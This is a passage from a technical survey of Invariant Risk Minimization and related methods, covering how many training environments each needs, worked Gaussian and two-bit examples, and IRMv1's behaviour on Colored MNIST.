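- **If E is at most dₑ** and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some linear representation satisfies the constraint, uses environment-dependent features, and has a lower error than the best predictor based on invariant features alone.

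In the second case, solving the IRM problem exactly gives the wrong answer. IRM selects the predictor with the lowest error among those that satisfy its constraint, and here that predictor uses environment-dependent features. Better optimization or more samples from the same environments would not help.

The threshold comes from counting equations. For a single Gaussian feature with mean y·a and variance b, the best classifier has weight 2a/b. Now combine the environment-dependent features into one, using a vector p of length 1. The combined feature has mean y·(p·μₑ) and variance σₑ², so its best weight is the same in every environment if

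p·μₑ = k σₑ² for every e,

where k is a constant. There is one equation per environment, and p and k together offer dₑ adjustable numbers. If the means are linearly independent and there are at most dₑ of them, a solution with non-zero k always exists. One more environment usually rules it out.

### How two unstable features can look stable

Suppose there are two environment-dependent features, all variances are 1, and the two labels are equally common. In environment A the features have means (1, 0), so only the first predicts the label. In environment B the means are (0, 1), so only the second does, and neither feature is stable across the two environments.

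Now take the combination along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is the sum of the two features divided by √2. Its mean is 0.707 in both environments and its variance is 1, so its best weight is 1.414 in both. It satisfies the IRM constraint. Suppose there is also a truly invariant feature, with mean 0.5. The accuracies are:

| Features used | Environments A and B | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|
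| Invariant feature alone | 69% | 69% |
| Combined feature alone | 76% | 24% |
| Both | 81% | 39% |

In the last column, the means of the environment-dependent features have changed sign. IRM chooses the predictor in the bottom row because it has the lowest error of those that satisfy the constraint. Ordinary training on an equal mix of the two environments gives the same linear predictor. The two environment-dependent features are symmetric in the pooled data, so ordinary training gives them equal weights, and the resulting predictor already satisfies the constraint.

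The middle row illustrates Theorem 5.3, which states that a predictor using only environment-dependent features can satisfy the constraint and still beat the best invariant predictor. With balanced labels, this happens in every environment where the combined feature has a larger mean relative to its standard deviation than the invariant features do. Here, the ratio is 0.707 for the combined feature and 0.5 for the invariant features. An analyst comparing them in the training environments would therefore find them equally stable and prefer the wrong one because it is more accurate.

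A third environment with means (−1, 0) rules out the combined feature. Its mean there is −0.707, so its best weight is −1.414 instead of 1.414. No other direction can replace it, because no nonzero direction has the same mean in all three environments.

The third environment has to be well chosen. If its means were (3, −2), the combined feature would still look stable, because the mean along (1, 1)/√2 would still be 0.707, even though the means are far from those in A and B and the environment-dependent features would predict the label almost perfectly. The points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) lie on one line, which the conditions of Theorem 5.1 exclude. Changing only the noise does not help either. If the variance in environment B were 2, the best weight for the direction (1, 2)/√5 would be 0.894 in both environments.

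In general, when all the variances are equal, the representation can keep only directions along which the means of all the environments agree. The first environment removes no directions, since it only sets the value that the others must match. Each later environment removes one direction, unless its mean lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the earlier means. Removing all dₑ directions therefore takes dₑ + 1 environments.

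Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six environment-dependent features. The invariant features could give 71.9% accuracy, while the environment-dependent ones could give 99.8% as long as their correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ordinary training and failed badly when the correlations reversed. With more than six, its performance under reversal was close to that of the best invariant predictor.

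A few runs found the invariant solution with exactly six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the competing solution is then a single point, which the optimizer can easily miss. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ordinary solution until they carefully tuned the penalty strength and learning rate. The experiment therefore supports the threshold for the objective but also shows that passing it does not make the problem easy to solve.

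### How many environments the results require

Suppose an image has 5 invariant features and 45 environment-dependent ones, and the learned representation has one dimension for each invariant feature. The approximate counts are:

| Invariant features | Environment-dependent features | Input dimensions | Arjovsky and colleagues | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 46 |
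| 25 | 25 | 50 | 27 | 26 |
| 5 | 45 | 784 | 936 | 46 |

The difference between 55 and 46 is small, and the two figures apply to different models. Theorem 9 concerns regression and allows the distribution of the invariant features to change between environments, while Theorem 5.1 concerns classification and keeps that distribution fixed.

Rosenfeld and colleagues criticize Theorem 9 because the number of environments it requires grows with the number of pixels, even when few hidden features lie behind them. This growth accounts for most of the difference between 936 and 46, but the analyst can avoid it if the mixture is exactly linear. In that case the 784 pixels vary in only 50 dimensions, so the vectors qₑ can never span the 780 dimensions that linear general position requires, and no number of environments would satisfy the condition on the raw pixels. A standard method such as principal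 component analysis can first compress the pixels to those 50 dimensions without losing anything, which reduces the required number to about 55. If the pictures lie on a curved surface instead, a linear compression may not recover the hidden features, but then neither theorem applies.

Even 46 environments is a lot. Beery and colleagues trained their wildlife classifier on photographs from ten locations, which would be enough for at most nine environment-dependent dimensions under Theorem 5.1, even if the photographs were linear mixtures. In their conference slides, Rosenfeld and colleagues write that having more environments than environment-dependent dimensions "seems unachievable in practice". They suggest that stronger assumptions might reduce the requirement to roughly the square root of dₑ, or even the logarithm of dₑ.

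Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach the same count for a regression model in which each environment-dependent feature equals Y times a coefficient, plus noise, and the coefficients change between environments. They show that, apart from exact coincidences, the invariant features are identifiable if the differences between the environments' coefficient vectors span all the environment-dependent dimensions. With d inputs and k invariant dimensions, that takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 46 in the example. If the coefficients are the same in every environment, the invariant features can't be identified, however much data is collected.

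Zhou and colleagues stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that fewer environments can be enough if the environment-dependent features vary in a structured way. An extreme case occurs in the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues when a second environment reverses every correlation, so that the means are μ in one environment and −μ in the other. Any combination that predicts the label in the first environment then needs a weight of the opposite sign in the second, so two environments are enough however large dₑ is. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, because μ and −μ are not linearly independent.

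Having enough environments also helps little if they are nearly alike. Under further regularity conditions, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of samples needed per environment grows with the inverse square of a measure of how much the environments differ, so halving this measure quadruples the data needed. In simulations with unmixed features, raising the measure from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that their method selected correctly from 20% to 100%. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised that share from 70% to 100%.

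### Why three environments were enough in simulation

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on regression problems with ten causes and ten effects of Y, using only three training environments. At rank 10, Theorem 9 would require more than 20 − 10 + 20/10 = 12. They tried eight versions of the problem, varying three things:

- whether the analyst saw the causes and effects directly or only a rotated mixture of them
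- whether a hidden variable influenced the causes, Y and the effects
- whether the noise in Y or the noise in its effects changed between environments.

The trainable form of IRM gave the most accurate weights in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training. ICP put little weight on the effects, but it also rejected most of the true causes, so its errors on the causal weights were large.

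A sufficient condition can require more than a particular problem needs, and Arjovsky and colleagues describe their theorem as "pessimistic". They suspect that two different environments are enough in many problems, because only the causal features can give the same average of Y in both. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, who include three of the inventors of IRM, give the equations for one version of the regression problem, which show why two can be enough. As in the earlier model with one cause and one effect, s is the variance of both the causes and the noise in Y, and the noise in the effects has variance 1.

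Let b be the vector of weights that a linear predictor puts on the effects. The prediction is a weighted sum of the extracted features, so the IRM constraint implies that it is uncorrelated with its own error. Every source of variation in the model scales with s, except for the noise in the effects. That noise enters both the prediction and the error with weights b, so the covariance between the prediction and its error is

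sK + |b|²,

where K depends on the weights but not on s. This must be zero in every environment. If it is zero for two different values of s, then K must be zero, and so must |b|². Two environments therefore force the weight on every effect to zero, whether there are ten effects or ten thousand. Once the effects are gone, minimizing the error gives the correct weights on the causes. The argument also works for a rotated mixture, because a linear representation can undo the rotation.

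This problem never satisfies linear general position at rank 10, even with a hundred environments. The environments differ only in s, so each vector qₑ is one fixed vector plus s times another. These vectors span at most two dimensions, while the condition requires more than ten. IRM succeeds here because the single change in s affects every predictor that uses an effect. This argument does not directly apply to the versions in which the noise in Y stays fixed and the noise in the effects changes, so the evidence for those versions is experimental.

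Aubin and colleagues also give a problem in which three environments are not enough. It is a classification task much like the Gaussian model, with five invariant features and five environment-dependent ones, whose means are new random values in each environment. With three environments, IRMv1 had an error of 48% to 49%, about the same as guessing, while a model trained with the environment-dependent features shuffled had an error close to zero. IRMv1 approached that level only with about six environments, which matches the predicted count of dₑ + 1.

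On the regression problem with the same numbers of features and environments, IRMv1 came much closer to the best achievable result. In the noisiest environment, its squared error was 21.3, compared with 19.9 for the model trained on shuffled effects and 24.2 for ordinary training. Adding more effects while keeping three environments did not hurt IRMv1 on the regression problem, but adding environment-dependent features hurt it on the classification task.

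In a third problem from Aubin and colleagues, modelled on the cows and camels example, the invariant features are a hundred times smaller in scale than the background features, so a predictor needs very large weights to use them. IRMv1 had errors of 42% to 50% with three environments. Adding more environments did not fix the failure, and ordinary training still outperformed IRMv1 as the number rose to ten.

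## Extra assumptions that lower the number of environments

IRM uses only the fact that the average of Y given the invariant features is the same in every environment. In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the distribution of those features given the label is also fixed, and only the dₑ environment-dependent features change. Several methods use this extra stability directly, and some of these need far fewer than dₑ + 1 environments but fail if it is missing.

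### Comparing class means and covariances

Wang, Si and colleagues propose two methods for the Gaussian model in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022). Both find the directions in the input that carry environment-dependent features, remove them, and train an ordinary linear classifier on the rest.

ISR-Mean, the version based on class means, averages the inputs of the positive examples in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so any difference between two averages comes from the environment-dependent features. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the averages differ. With E environments there are at most E − 1 independent differences, so removing all dₑ environment-dependent directions takes dₑ + 1 environments.

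This is the same number as for IRM, and ISR-Mean fails in the same way when the environments are badly chosen. With the earlier environments A and B, whose means were (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can remove the direction (1, −1) but cannot detect that the combination (1, 1)/√2 is misleading. The advantage of ISR-Mean is that it is easier to compute, because it uses principal component analysis and linear classification, which avoid the poor solutions where an optimizer can get stuck with IRM's objective.

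ISR-Cov, the version based on covariances, needs only two environments, the minimum for any method, however large dₑ is. It subtracts the covariance matrix of the positive examples in one environment from that in the other, which cancels out the invariant features. In the Gaussian model, all the environment-dependent features in an environment share one variance, so if that variance differs between the two environments, they all appear in the difference. The directions in which the difference is zero therefore contain only invariant features.

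Suppose the two environment-dependent features each have variance 1 in environment A and 2 in environment B, while the invariant feature has variance 1 in both. IRM still accepts the combination (1, 2)/√5, as the previous section showed. ISR-Cov keeps only the invariant feature, because the difference in variance between the environments is 0 for that feature and 1 for each of the others.

If the variance is the same in both environments, the difference is zero everywhere and the method provides no information. If only one of the two variances changes, the other feature looks invariant. If the variances are merely close, sampling noise can hide the change in finite samples. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the results from several pairs of environments.

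Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the benchmark problems of Aubin and colleagues, with five invariant features, five environment-dependent ones and 10,000 samples per environment. On the Gaussian problem, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov needs variances that differ between environments, but this problem keeps them all fixed, so Wang and colleagues had to alter it to test ISR-Cov. On the altered version, ISR-Cov succeeded with two environments.

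Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) compares the averages of each class separately across environments. With k classes, E environments give up to k(E − 1) differences, so the number needed falls to dₑ/k, rounded up, plus one. With dₑ = 45 environment-dependent dimensions and ten classes, that is 6 environments instead of 46. Two classes would reduce it to 24, except in the original Gaussian model, where the means of the two classes are mirror images, so the second class adds no new information.

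This works only if the differences point in enough separate directions. The condition that Wang and colleagues state is slightly too weak to ensure this, because it concerns the means themselves, not their differences. For example, ten class means could span all five environment-dependent dimensions but be identical in two environments, leaving no differences to use.

Their regression version compares the average of all the inputs in each environment and needs dₑ + 1 environments. It assumes that the causes of Y have the same distribution in every environment, which Arjovsky and colleagues did not require. The method would discard any cause whose average differed between environments.

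### Matching covariances in rounds

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that the environment-dependent features share one variance. In its model, the covariance matrix of these features has two parts in each environment. The first has bounded size but is otherwise arbitrary, and even an adversary may choose it. The second is a random matrix GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normal variables, redrawn for each environment. This random part makes exact coincidences between environments very unlikely.

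The method divides the environments into separate groups and uses one group per round:

1. Find the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the covariances, among examples with the same label, agree across the group.
2. Discard everything outside those directions.
3. Repeat with a new group until the number of directions equals the number of invariant features, which the analyst has to know in advance.
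4. Train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose two independent environment-dependent features have variances 1 and 2 in one environment, and 2 and 1 in another. Their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.5 in both environments, so the first round can keep it along with the invariant feature. The first round cannot also keep their difference, because the covariance between the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, changes from −0.5 to 0.5. A second round, using another group of environments in which the variance of the sum changes, then removes the sum as well.

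Chen and colleagues use a rough count to explain why fewer environments are needed. Choosing k directions out of d involves about kd adjustable numbers, and each environment imposes about k² equations, so ruling out wrong choices takes about d/k environments. Going straight from 50 dimensions to 5 would take about ten. Halving the number of environment-dependent dimensions takes only a few environments, and 45 dimensions need about six halvings. Each halving should use a new group of environments because a combination that matches by chance in one group has no particular reason to match in the next.

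They describe the total as O(log dₑ) environments and prove that the method finds the invariant predictor with high probability. However, their theorem leaves out logarithmic factors in the size of each group. In the supporting lemma, the group size also grows with log dₑ, so the proof as written gives a total of order (log dₑ)². Both totals grow far more slowly than dₑ, but they don't give the constants needed to calculate the number of environments for a particular dataset.

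The random covariances do not help methods that do not use them. Chen and colleagues prove that with at most dₑ environments and linearly independent means, some combination of environment-dependent features still satisfies the IRM constraint. Each environment restricts the weights of the combination to an ellipsoid that passes through zero. Such ellipsoids generally meet in an even number of points, so they must share a point other than zero. Ordinary training can also fail in this model. If a linear classifier's accuracy is above a certain threshold in every training environment, it does no better than chance when the means of the environment-dependent features change sign.

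Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple algorithm can solve their model with a constant number of environments, and Wang and colleagues describe that algorithm as similar to ISR-Cov. ISR-Cov would have solved the example above in one step, because it requires a direction's covariance with every input to stay the same, and the scaled sum's covariance with the first feature goes from 0.71 to 1.41. Chen and colleagues call their simple algorithm "extremely brittle" because it depends so heavily on the model. They prefer matching because it can also be applied to neural networks, and their aim was partly to explain why existing matching methods work.

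In their simulations with 3 invariant and 32 environment-dependent features, iterative matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments between 3 and 15. But matching does not depend on whether a feature is useful. For a noisy version of the MNIST handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues expected the matching stage to miss the features that identify the digit, so they trained the matching and the classifier together.

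### Fixing the average prediction for each label

IRM requires the average label, given the prediction, to stay the same across environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) instead requires the average prediction, given the label, to stay the same. The trainable version of this approach, called MRI-v1, only requires the average product of the prediction and the label to be equal in all environments.

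For a linear predictor, that average is a weighted sum of the averages of Y times each hidden feature. If the distributions of the label and the invariant features are fixed, the invariant features contribute the same amount in every environment, so the contribution of the environment-dependent features must also be constant. Each environment after the first adds one linear equation on their weights, so dₑ + 1 environments in general position force those weights to zero.

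MRI doesn't reduce the number of environments needed. With balanced labels in the Gaussian model, the average product of Y and a feature is that feature's class mean, so MRI-v1 uses the same information as ISR-Mean and fails on the same sets of environments. MRI's theorem is more general because it doesn't require binary labels or Gaussian noise. With squared error, the constraints are linear and the problem has no misleading local minima.

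The assumption about fixed distributions is a serious restriction. In the original model, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, two environments with s = 10 and s = 20 were enough for IRM. But the average product of X1 and Y is s, so it doubles from 10 to 20, and MRI-v1 rejects the correct predictor. The average product of X2 and Y also doubles, from 20 to 40, so the only weights that satisfy the constraint give X1 −2 times the weight of X2. That combination is uncorrelated with Y, so the best permitted predictor is zero for every input, with twice the error of X1 alone.

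The full MRI condition fails differently on this model. In both environments, the average of X1 given Y is Y/2 and the average of X2 given Y is Y. Both variables satisfy the condition, so it cannot distinguish the cause from the effect.

### Features outside the range seen in training

Adding environments did not stop IRMv1 from failing on the cows and camels problem of Aubin and colleagues. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) explains this kind of failure by the support of the features, the set of values they can take. The paper studies linear classification problems in which a weighted sum of the invariant features determines the label, apart from random label errors that are equally common in every environment.

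They prove that no algorithm can guarantee success in new environments if the training data are bounded and leave a gap around the true boundary between the classes, and the invariant features may take values outside the training range. Suppose the label is positive when Z1 > 0. In training, the absolute value of Z1 is between 1 and 2, and Z2 is between −1 and 1. The rule Z1 + 0.5·Z2 > 0 then gives the same label as the true rule on every training example. The two rules disagree at Z1 = 1 and Z2 = −4, but the training data can't show which is right, and more environments within the same range would not help. Linear regression does not have this problem, because weights identified on a limited range also apply outside it.

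Ahuja and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the training data cover every value that the invariant feature can take, but not every value of the environment-dependent one. The invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and equals the label. The other feature matches the label with a probability that varies by environment but is always above one half. A classifier can give the second feature some weight and still make no training errors, as long as the first has more. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75, it classifies all four combinations of 0s and 1s correctly. If the second feature takes the value −1 in a new environment, a positive example scores 0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong. This classifier satisfies the IRM constraint when the loss is the error rate, even with infinitely many training environments.

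The proposed remedy is an information bottleneck, which selects, from the predictors that are accurate enough, the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. If the two features agree 90% of the time, keeping both gives an entropy of 1.47 bits, while keeping either one gives 1 bit. Only the invariant feature gives 1 bit with no errors. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the output, because entropy is hard to optimize directly.

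The bottleneck can also select the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends on two random bits and is wrong 25% of the time, while an environment-dependent bit matches the label 80% to 90% of the time. The bottleneck selects the environment-dependent bit because it is simpler and more accurate, so an invariance constraint has to exclude it. Ahuja and colleagues call the invariant features "partially informative" in cases like this, where the rest of the input contains additional information about the label, and "fully informative" when it does not.

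Their table compares ordinary training and IRM, each with and without the bottleneck. In linear classification, when the training data cover the values of both kinds of feature, all four methods succeed if the invariant features are fully informative, but only the two IRM methods succeed if they are partially informative. When the environment-dependent features can leave the training range, ordinary training and IRM both fail without the bottleneck. Adding it to either one is enough if the invariant features are fully informative, but if they are partially informative, only IRM with the bottleneck succeeds. In linear regression, neither kind of feature has to stay within the training range. All four methods succeed with fully informative features, and only the two IRM methods succeed with partially informative ones.

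The theorem for the repaired, fully informative case sets no minimum number of environments. It requires that the training data cover the invariant features and that each environment-dependent feature be a linear function of them plus independent noise. For partially informative features in regression, the bottleneck does not reduce the number of environments needed. The theorem for that case requires more than 2d environments for d inputs, or more than 100 for 50 inputs.

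Ahuja and colleagues argue that the fully informative case is usual in datasets labelled by people, who look at the animal and not the background. Blurred pictures are an exception, because the labeller may rely on the scenery. Since an analyst may not know which case applies, Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining IRM with the bottleneck.

Their simulations only partly support this advice. On the cows and camels problem with three environments, ordinary training had an error of 42% and IRM 45%, and adding the bottleneck reduced both to zero. With six environments, ordinary training with the bottleneck had an error of 2%, but IRM with the bottleneck had an error of 43%. On the Gaussian problem, where the invariant features are partially informative, the bottleneck did not help with three environments. With six, plain IRM had the lowest error, at 14%.

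### Guarantees for most new environments

The results so far aim for a predictor that works in every permitted environment. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, settle for one whose invariance carries over to most of them. They assume that the training environments and the future ones are random draws from the same distribution over interventions in a linear structural equation model. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard type of guarantee in learning theory.)

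One example shows why a guarantee for every environment can be unattainable. X1 always equals 1, and X2 to Xn form a chain that leads to the target. In each environment, each variable in the chain is set to 0 with probability one half and otherwise copies the one before it. If even one variable is set to 0, X1 has no effect on the target, so X1 has the same relation to the target in every environment except the one in which no variable is set to 0. With n = 20, that environment turns up about once in 524,000 draws. An analyst who never sees it will wrongly accept X1 as invariant, but the mistake will rarely matter.

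Parulekar and colleagues treat "this representation is approximately invariant here" as a yes-or-no property of an environment. Learning theory then gives the number of examples, in this case environments, after which a property that has held every time will probably hold for most new draws. If the analyst will accept failure in a fraction δ of new environments, the number of training environments is of the following order:

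- **Any interventions, with n observed variables:** n⁴/δ
- **Fixing the values of k particular variables:** k⁴/δ
- **Changing the equations of k particular variables, each with at most m direct causes:** m⁴ᵏ/δ
- **Any interventions, observed through a linear mixture:** n⁸/δ

For ten variables and δ = 5%, the general bound is about 200,000 environments before any constant factor, and the bound for mixtures is about two billion. Interventions that fix the same two variables need only about 320, regardless of how many other variables there are. But these bounds do not require the general position conditions, which real environments may not meet. Parulekar and colleagues also allow for finite samples within each environment.

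In a simulation with seven variables and between 3 and 20 training environments, most of the approximately invariant sets of variables stayed invariant in a large share of new environments, so the bounds may be very pessimistic. The share was lower when the new environments came from a different distribution, a case the guarantee does not cover. The chosen variables are also not guaranteed to be direct causes. In the chain example, X1 passes almost every test even though it affects the target only through the other variables.

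### Assumptions and environment counts

All the methods below assume linear mixing or, for the last, linear structural equations.

| Method | Further assumptions | Environments needed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean | Invariant features have fixed class means; the other features' means are in general position | dₑ + 1 | Means that lie on a common line or plane |
| ISR with k classes | The same for each class, with class means that shift in different directions | dₑ/k, rounded up, plus 1 | Classes whose means shift together |
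| ISR-Cov | Invariant features have a fixed covariance; the variance of all the others changes | 2 | Equal or nearly equal variances |
| Iterative feature matching | Invariant features have a fixed distribution given the label; the others' covariances have an independent random part | Order log dₑ, or (log dₑ)² with the hidden factors | Covariances that vary too little or in a structured way |
| MRI-v1 | Fixed distributions of the label and invariant features; general position | dₑ + 1 | A change in either distribution |
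| Ordinary training with a bottleneck | Fully informative invariant features, whose values the training data cover | No stated minimum | Other features that add information about the label, or new values of the invariant features |
| IRM with a bottleneck, for regression | General position | More than 2d | Too few environments, or environments that differ in too few ways |
| PAC guarantee | Training and future environments come from one distribution | Order n⁴/δ, or n⁸/δ for mixtures | Future environments from another distribution |

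## The trainable penalty and its linear classifier

Checking the IRM constraint exactly would require solving an optimization problem for each environment at every training step, to confirm that no other classifier has a lower error there. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1. It is still in use; *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, applies it to text classifiers.

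### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The first step replaces the constraint with a penalty. Training now minimizes

Σₑ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far the classifier w is from the best one in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For squared error and a linear classifier, the best weights in environment e are wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. Gradient descent can move away from the right representation if D is the squared distance between w and wₑ, which is the obvious choice. An example is the model in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, with s = 10, features X1 and c·X2, and w = (1, 0). The right representation has c = 0, where D is zero. But when c is small and not zero, the best classifier needs a very large weight on the second feature, 0.909/c, to offset the scaling. D is therefore about 83 at c = 0.1, 1.7 at c = 1 and 0.8 at c = 10, so gradient descent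 would push c away from zero.

The second step removes the matrix inverse. Least-squares weights satisfy the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so D can instead be defined as the squared size of the difference between the two sides. In the example this gives D = (cs)² = 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

The new penalty can still be reduced without changing the predictions, since halving every feature and doubling w cuts D to a quarter. The third step prevents this by fixing w in advance. In principle, this loses no generality, because the representation can absorb any rescaling. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, a single feature and the fixed classifier w = 1 are enough. Φ is then the whole predictor. With squared error, this predictor satisfies the constraint for some linear representation exactly when the average product of its prediction and its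 error is zero in every environment.

The last step writes this condition as a derivative, so that it also works for other losses, such as cross-entropy. IRMv1 is:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ.

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the penalty is positive. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training. As λ grows, its solutions approach those of IRM restricted to linear classifiers.

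### What a linear classifier can miss

The theorems in the previous two sections assumed a linear mixing function. IRMv1 also assumes a linear classifier. Φ can be a neural network, so it could in principle undo a nonlinear mixture, but IRMv1 tests the result only by rescaling it. With an unrestricted classifier, the constraint is much stronger. For cross-entropy, as Lopez-Paz notes, it requires the label to be independent of the environment given the features. IRMv1 replaces this requirement with one equation per environment.

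A linear rule may therefore have to discard a true cause. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. X is the only cause of Y and determines it exactly. With Φ(X) = X, an unrestricted classifier can square its input and predict Y perfectly in every environment. But X and X² are uncorrelated, so the best linear weight on X is zero in every environment, and the only invariant linear rule predicts zero. Adding a constant does not help, because the best constant is the variance of X, which differs between environments. A representation flexible enough to compute X² would solve the problem.

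A flexible representation does not prevent the opposite mistake of accepting a predictor that is not invariant. Predicting zero for every input always has zero penalty, even if the average of Y differs between environments. The error term discourages this predictor, but Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other predictors that are not invariant could have both low error and zero penalty.

### Colored MNIST

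Their main test of IRMv1 on images is Colored MNIST, a two-class problem made from handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, with 25% of labels then flipped at random. Each image is red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Colour is therefore the better guide during training and a very bad one afterwards. The average accuracies over ten runs were:

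| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 performed almost as well as the grayscale model, which cannot use colour. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 settings that gave the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. An analyst without access to the test environment could not choose the IRMv1 settings this way.

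Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and squared error. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training, but the IRMv1 model with the best training objective did notably worse on the test environment than predicting zero every time. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, selected models by their accuracy on the training environments instead. IRMv1 then lost its whole advantage, scoring 9.9% in the reversed environment compared with 10.0% for ordinary training. The original result shows that some settings of IRMv1 can ignore colour, but an analyst also needs a way to find those settings.

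### False solutions in a two-bit problem

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits to see what the penalty does with unlimited data. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 represents the digit and differs from Y with probability α in every environment, while X2 represents the colour and differs from Y with a probability β that depends on the environment.

With the error rates of Colored MNIST, IRM restricted to linear classifiers finds the right predictor. But suppose α is 10% and the training environments have β = 20% and β = 25%. The invariant bit is now the more reliable one in training, which ought to make the problem easier. The exact solutions are as follows, with losses equal to half the mean squared error:

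| Predictor | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Loss at β = 20% | Loss at β = 25% | Loss at β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The restricted version relies on the environment-dependent bit more than ordinary training does, so its performance drops more when the correlation reverses. Raising λ makes this worse because it moves the IRMv1 solution smoothly from the ordinary solution towards the false solution.

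The equations, which Léon Bottou worked out for Kamath and colleagues, show where the false solution comes from. Write the predictor as w1·X1 + w2·X2, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β be the correlations of the two bits with Y. The average product of prediction and error is zero when

w1² + w2² + 2ab·w1w2 = a·w1 + b·w2.

Each environment gives one such equation, with its own b. Subtracting one environment's equation from another's leaves

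w2(2a·w1 − 1) = 0.

This holds when w2 = 0, which gives either the zero predictor or the true invariant one, w1 = a. It also holds when w1 = 1/(2a) and w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). These two extra solutions exist when a² is greater than one half, that is, when α is below 14.6% or above 85.4%. The Colored MNIST benchmark happens to use α = 25%, where they do not exist.

The extra solutions do not depend on b, so they satisfy the constraint in every possible environment of this family. Adding environments cannot rule them out and can only change which solution has the lowest average loss. At α = 10%, the false solution in the table has a loss of 0.25 − 0.165b, compared with 0.18 for the true one, so its loss is lower whenever β is below about 28.8%. Adding any number of environments with β under 28% therefore still leads to the false solution being chosen. The true solution has the lowest average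 loss only if the average β across the training environments is between about 29% and 71%.

The false predictor passes because its errors cancel. When both bits are +1, it predicts 0.956, while the actual average of Y is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, it predicts 0.294, while the actual averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Its predictions are too far from zero when the bits agree and too close to zero when they disagree. No single multiplier can correct both errors, so the derivative is zero. A nonlinear classifier could correct them separately, but it would need different corrections in the two environments, so true IRM rejects this predictor.

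Kamath and colleagues find that the kind of false solution seen with squared error also occurs with logistic loss when α is below 7.7%. The effect was milder in neural networks trained on a matching version of Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 lost its advantage and did about as well as ordinary training. IRMv1's disadvantage became more visible when the network processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

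Even without the restriction to linear classifiers, IRM could still choose a predictor that does poorly in a new environment. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average of Y given X1 alone is 0.3 times X1, and the average given X2 alone is 0.3 times X2, so both one-variable predictors are truly invariant. A predictor that uses both variables is not, because the average of Y given both differs between environments. The environments also differ in how often X2 is zero. If X2 is rarely zero in training, IRM chooses X2 because its error is lower. In a new environment where X2 is almost always zero, that predictor is barely better than always predicting zero, while X1 works as well as before.

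The two versions of IRM also differ in what Kamath and colleagues can prove about unseen environments. Suppose the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments' probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter, so that their behaviour over a small range determines them everywhere. Then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant in the full sense. For linear classifiers, their general proof requires infinitely many training environments. Continuity alone is not enough for either version, because a feature's error rate could stay constant throughout the training range and change just outside it.

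### Noisy samples and the penalty weight

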